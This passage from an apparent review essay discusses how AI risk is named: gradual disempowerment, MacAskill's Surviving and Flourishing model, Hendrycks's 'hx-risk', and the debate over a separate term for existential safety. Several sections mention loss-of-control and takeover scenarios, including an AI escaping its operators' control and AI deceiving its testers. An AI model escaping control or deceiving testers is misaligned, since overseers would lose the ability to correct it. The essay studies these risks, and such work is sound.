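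The objection is a fair criticism of the forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. That is a reason to expect a struggle, but they say little about how it might go. Still, a struggle doesn't guarantee that people would keep their influence, and they would be less able to resist the longer they waited.

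People who classify risks have adopted the idea of gradual disempowerment, but sometimes they change it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses it to map a path called "gradual loss of control", in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to live. This path includes absolute disempowerment but leaves out the version in which people remain comfortable, which is harder to notice. The paper also defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions until a critical event sets off a catastrophe, whereas gradual disempowerment doesn't need a critical event.

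### Surviving and flourishing

People could avoid all these dangers and still make poor use of the future. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, distinguishes two quantities that people could increase to improve the future. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be on average if people avoid that loss, as a share of the best they could feasibly achieve.

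The expected value of the future is Surviving multiplied by Flourishing. In MacAskill's main illustration, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible value. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising Flourishing to 100% instead would bring it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Even increasing Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival.

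In general, with S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, the ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S). The first three rows below use inputs from *Better Futures*, and the last adds an invented pessimist:

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
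| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The pessimist thinks humanity will probably not survive but would do fairly well if it did, and so has four times as much to gain from survival as from flourishing. Flourishing offers the larger gain whenever S is greater than F.

These are the gains from solving each problem completely, and nobody knows how to do that. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. In favor of his view, he adds that a world that needs rescuing from extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average even if it survives.

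"Surviving" is a slightly misleading name, because it excludes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. If AI took over and kept people alive in a shelter on a ruined planet, they would not have survived in this sense. The poor future counts as survival with little flourishing, provided it has some real value. This description is useful, but it doesn't fit well with the usual definition of existential risk. Permanently losing 90% of humanity's potential sounds like an existential catastrophe, but MacAskill reserves that term for losing nearly all of it.

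Goalcraft would be one way to work on flourishing. MacAskill suggests giving advanced AI good and reflective values as well as making it accept correction, and preventing small groups from seizing power. But he thinks people know almost nothing about what the best future looks like, and that committing to one picture of it now would be a great mistake. He prefers to aim for "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Viatopia would probably have little existential risk, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making large decisions.

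### "hx-risk"

*Suicidal Compassion*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published in AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, attacks people who could accept that the best feasible future might not contain any humans. It distinguishes "x-risk", an existential threat to intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI, from "hx-risk", an existential threat to humans specifically. If humanity died out and blissful AI systems inherited the universe, the hx-risk would have been large and the x-risk negligible.

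Hendrycks didn't invent the pair. According to the essay, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research centre in Oxford, sometimes used it to play down the harm of human extinction. This reading may be uncharitable, since people who wanted to play down human extinction would hardly need a special term for it. Anyone who thinks happy AI systems could matter morally has a reason to distinguish the two risks, whichever worries them more.

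In the essay, Hendrycks uses the distinction to warn about utilitarians at AI companies. Total utilitarianism doesn't favour humans over other beings that can be happy, so it seems to imply that AI should replace people if AI systems could be much happier with the same resources. Hendrycks cites Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that roughly another 5% would accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. He concedes that perhaps none of the influential people he names want extinction, but fears they would risk it for the sake of a happier universe.

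Hendrycks also criticises a compromise discussed by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which AI systems would receive 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. He compares the human share to a terrarium. If the AI systems reached a billion galaxies, humans would get 100,000 of them. It isn't obvious whether this outcome would count as an "hx" catastrophe, because humans would survive with far more than they have now but would lose nearly all the resources they might have had.

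"Hx-risk" is a useful term only if "x-risk" refers to intelligent life in general, and it adds little if existential risk already includes all human extinction. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of Hendrycks's essay, one person said that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction. Another pointed out that even somebody who wanted happy AI successors would first have to solve alignment, because a misaligned AI would pursue whatever goals it happened to have. They argued about utilitarianism without using "hx-risk", which seems to appear rarely outside the essay.

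## The case against a separate word for existential risk

Nearly everyone who proposed these terms thought the gravest dangers from AI needed their own name, but some philosophers, safety engineers and researchers on bias think a separate name does harm. People who study extinction under a separate name may end up with separate conferences and funders, and stop learning from those who study the damage AI already does.

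### One field for every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue this most carefully. They compare two ideas of the field:

- On the *Safety Conception*, research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and using AI.
- On the *Catastrophic Conception*, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future AI.

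Many researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but in practice they often follow the Catastrophic Conception, for example by treating work on privacy as marginal.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method called conceptual engineering. They ask which meaning of "AI safety" would serve people best, whatever the phrase means now. They think a good concept should explain why the field's typical research belongs together and help reduce harm from AI.

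One objection to the Catastrophic Conception is that it explains the field badly, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and isn't tied to any particular size of harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both, and researchers who study only one miss this common cause. Similarly, AI that permanently deprived people of political power by undermining democracy would be a larger version of a problem that misinformation researchers already study.

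One argument against a separate word concerns reducing harm and compares two imagined research communities. One chooses projects and expert advisers by how much they could reduce harm of any kind, and the other considers only catastrophic harm from future AI. The second community automatically passes over some useful work. It also rewards researchers for claiming that their results will carry over to future AI. Two teams might run much the same experiment on a present-day model, but only the team that makes this claim gets credit for safety research. A company could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective rules.

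Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and conferences to publish both kinds of research together. Their argument is against any separate discipline for existential risks from advanced AI, whatever its name, so it also applies to "AI existential safety". It doesn't rule out "beneficial AI", because research on how AI could help people flourish isn't about preventing harm and so falls outside the Safety Conception.

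### Where a defender would resist

A defender of "existential safety" can accept much of this. Critch's definition of "AI safety" was about as broad as the Safety Conception, which is why he wanted a longer name for work on extinction. A broad field can still need a word for one of its problems, as medicine needs the word "cancer".

The defender can also accept that small and large harms often have the same causes, but deny that they call for the same response. A company that discovers bias in its hiring software can fix the software and compensate the people it harmed. Nobody can do that after extinction, so learning from accidents works for hiring bias but not for extinction. The narrow name also doesn't have to exclude research on ethics, since Critch rated fairness and accountability among the most helpful areas for existential safety.

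The argument about reducing harm is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a broad field that judges every project on its merits with a narrow field that doesn't, which almost guarantees that the broad one wins. Real funders don't know how much harm each project would prevent, and defining their field more broadly wouldn't help them find out. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. That is 8 million expected deaths a year, enough to put it near the top of a list of dangers ranked by expected deaths. Funders who went by recorded deaths would wrongly put it at the bottom. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns against this mistake, noting that people tend to dismiss unlikely events even when the consequences would be very severe.

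Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that catastrophic risk would lose priority in a broad field. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if work on it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more. Anyone who shares that suspicion loses little by dropping the separate word, but someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely has more to lose if funders misjudge which work prevents the most harm.

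### What engineers mean by "safe"

Heidy Khlaaf wrote *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, and it reappeared as a preprint in June 2026. The report makes a different complaint, that AI researchers confuse safety with a system doing what people intend. In engineering terms, value alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy somebody's needs. Safety means preventing the system from harming people, property or the environment, even when it meets its requirements.

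Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, speed up or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cut in front of a lorry to reach the correct lane could meet the first requirement and violate the second.

Khlaaf's argument supports separating alignment from safety, as Critch and Krueger also wanted. Khlaaf points out that harm can come from the intent itself, as in the general's coup. Even good intentions don't remove the need for a risk assessment, because a complex system can do unexpected damage while meeting a well-meant specification.

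The complaint gives less support to a separate word for extinction. Safety engineers already distinguish grave hazards from minor ones by rating each for severity and likelihood. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model's biased output has "critical" severity, because it might lead to injuries to several people, and a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Extinction could go at the top of the same severity scale. This is probably the best practical alternative to a new vocabulary, though someone would still have to estimate the likelihood of extinction by AI without past cases to draw on.

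Khlaaf also wants developers to define the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, because a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess them all. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, similarly argues that nobody can assure safety without considering the intended use, because people accept different harms in a school and in a hospital. A defender of a separate word would reply that an AI that escaped its operators' control wouldn't stay within the conditions they had chosen. Harding and Kirk-Giannini likewise reject the idea that AI safety is just a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to harm people.

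Other safety engineers worry that narrow definitions leave out some harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that a misaligned chatbot that flatters its users could reinforce their biases or harm them psychologically, and that some definitions omit such harms to focus on a few specific hazards.

### Misleading words

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list what is wrong with the usual words for the two sides:

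| Word | What is misleading about it |
|---|---|
| "Short term" | Bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and the phrase can make people who work on them sound short-sighted. |
| "Long term" | AI that people can't control might do serious harm within a decade, and the phrase lets its users congratulate themselves on their foresight. |
| "Ethics" | Protecting future generations is an ethical aim too. |
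| "Safety" | Using it only for extinction leaves out harms such as biased policing. |
| "Alignment" | It suggests bringing two well-defined things into line, but people's preferences conflict, and disadvantaged people may have learned to want too little. |

Häggström also wants to abandon "long-term", because by 2024 many experts expected the decisive advances in AI to come within ten years. But he keeps the distinction between AI ethics and AI safety, which he finds convenient and which matches an existing division of labour.

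The objection to "safety" in this list is that it is a broad word for a narrow problem, and "existential safety" avoids this. The new name does less about Bristow and colleagues' main worry, that people sort themselves into two camps and stop trusting each other, because they could do that under any pair of names.

### How far apart the camps are

Two studies from 2025 counted papers to find out what the field looks like, and they seem at first to disagree.

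Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large research indexes for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by following references to and from 11 influential papers. After reading them all, they kept 383 and sorted the risks those papers addressed into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled examples that confuse an image classifier. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes papers directly about existential risk.

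"AI Safety for Everyone" (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) concludes that AI safety continues the ordinary work of making technology safe. It argues that identifying the field with existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

The sample shows that "AI safety" can describe much work unrelated to extinction, but it is poor evidence of how much work on extinction exists. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out most preprints and all discussions on forums such as LessWrong, where much of that work appears. The search word "robust" also brings in papers on statistical reliability whose authors may not consider themselves safety researchers.

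For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 remaining papers, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both.

They then found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author could reach each other in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

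The divide is real, but some of the results are less dramatic than they sound. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the groups, and Roytburg and Miller infer that contact depends on very few people. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from how researchers collaborate in general. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched keywords from both lists.

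The two studies are compatible because they define "safety" differently. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), a study of where research on race and AI ends up, calls its definitions "our main design decision" and classes discrimination as ethics and loss of control as safety. It aimed to see what falls outside the definition that now governs the field, without settling whether race "really" belongs to safety. Many of the papers on noisy data that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted would probably fall outside that definition too.

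### Whether broad words hide extinction

Defenders of a separate word reply that a broad one lets people overlook the gravest risk. *Astra* (2026), for example, divides AI safety risks in India into 37 classes, covering areas from school education to digital lending, and excludes existential and catastrophic risks as speculative in India's current circumstances. The paper states this exclusion openly, but someone who saw only the 37 classes might think they covered all of AI safety.

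*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) suggests that extreme risks helped to make "AI safety" so prominent and so broad. If so, other problems gained attention from a term that got much of its importance from the risk of extinction. This is a more respectable version of the dilution that people who said "notkilleveryoneism" complained about.

The best-known broad definition is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Loss of control" is one of eight risks under these headings and takes up eight of the 52 pages in the chapter on risks, while extinction has no heading of its own.

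The section on loss of control does say, near the beginning, that some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", while others consider them implausible. It describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. But the executive summary's paragraph on loss of control, which may be all a busy minister reads, doesn't mention extinction.

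Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, which they define as a system's failure to work as its developer or user intended. But they also discuss people who deliberately direct an AI to undermine human control, and such an AI would be working as intended. They mostly set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely too much on AI, and partly discuss similar scenarios under human autonomy. Gradual disempowerment is therefore easy to miss, even though it could end in extinction.

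"Loss of control" can't replace "existential risk" either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, and that AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone losing control of it. Even people who start from a broad category may need a narrower concept to divide it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses existential catastrophe to separate "strict" loss of control, which nobody can contain, from less absolute forms. It also observes that "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase from the international report's definition, could literally describe a world with nobody left to regain it.

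Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to risks that arise from the most advanced AI. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, and left those subjects to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. Roytburg and Miller had complained that even the 2025 edition largely neglected bias. On this evidence, researchers who study present harms have at least as much reason to fear the official use of "safety" as people worried about extinction do.

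### What would settle it

Alarm about extinction could make people more interested in every danger from AI, rather than taking attention away from present harms as critics often assume. The critics would be right if the total amount of attention were fixed, but Häggström reports two preliminary studies that suggest it can grow. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after extinction became front-page news in spring 2023, though other events could explain the rise. The other was an experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with AI ethics problems.

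These studies tested the effect of the subject, not of having a separate word for it, which is what the dispute is about. Researchers could test the effect of the word by giving funders the same list of research proposals, sometimes all under "AI safety" and sometimes with a separate heading for "existential safety", and comparing how they divide the money. Roytburg and Miller's data can't show whether the new name widened the gap, because they begin in 2020, the year Critch and Krueger introduced it. Data from before 2020 might make that comparison possible.

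Evidence on how well safety techniques carry over to more capable AI would also help. If the methods that stop today's chatbots from producing hate speech also stopped much more capable AI from deceiving its testers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument from continuity would be considerably stronger. If they didn't, a funder that supported only work on problems like hate speech might wrongly believe it was also addressing deception.

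People would still disagree about the size of the risk if it had its own word. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but recommended continued monitoring as AI becomes more autonomous. Hubinger, at Anthropic, had sounded far more alarmed a month earlier. Government bodies also differ. According to the same review, South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
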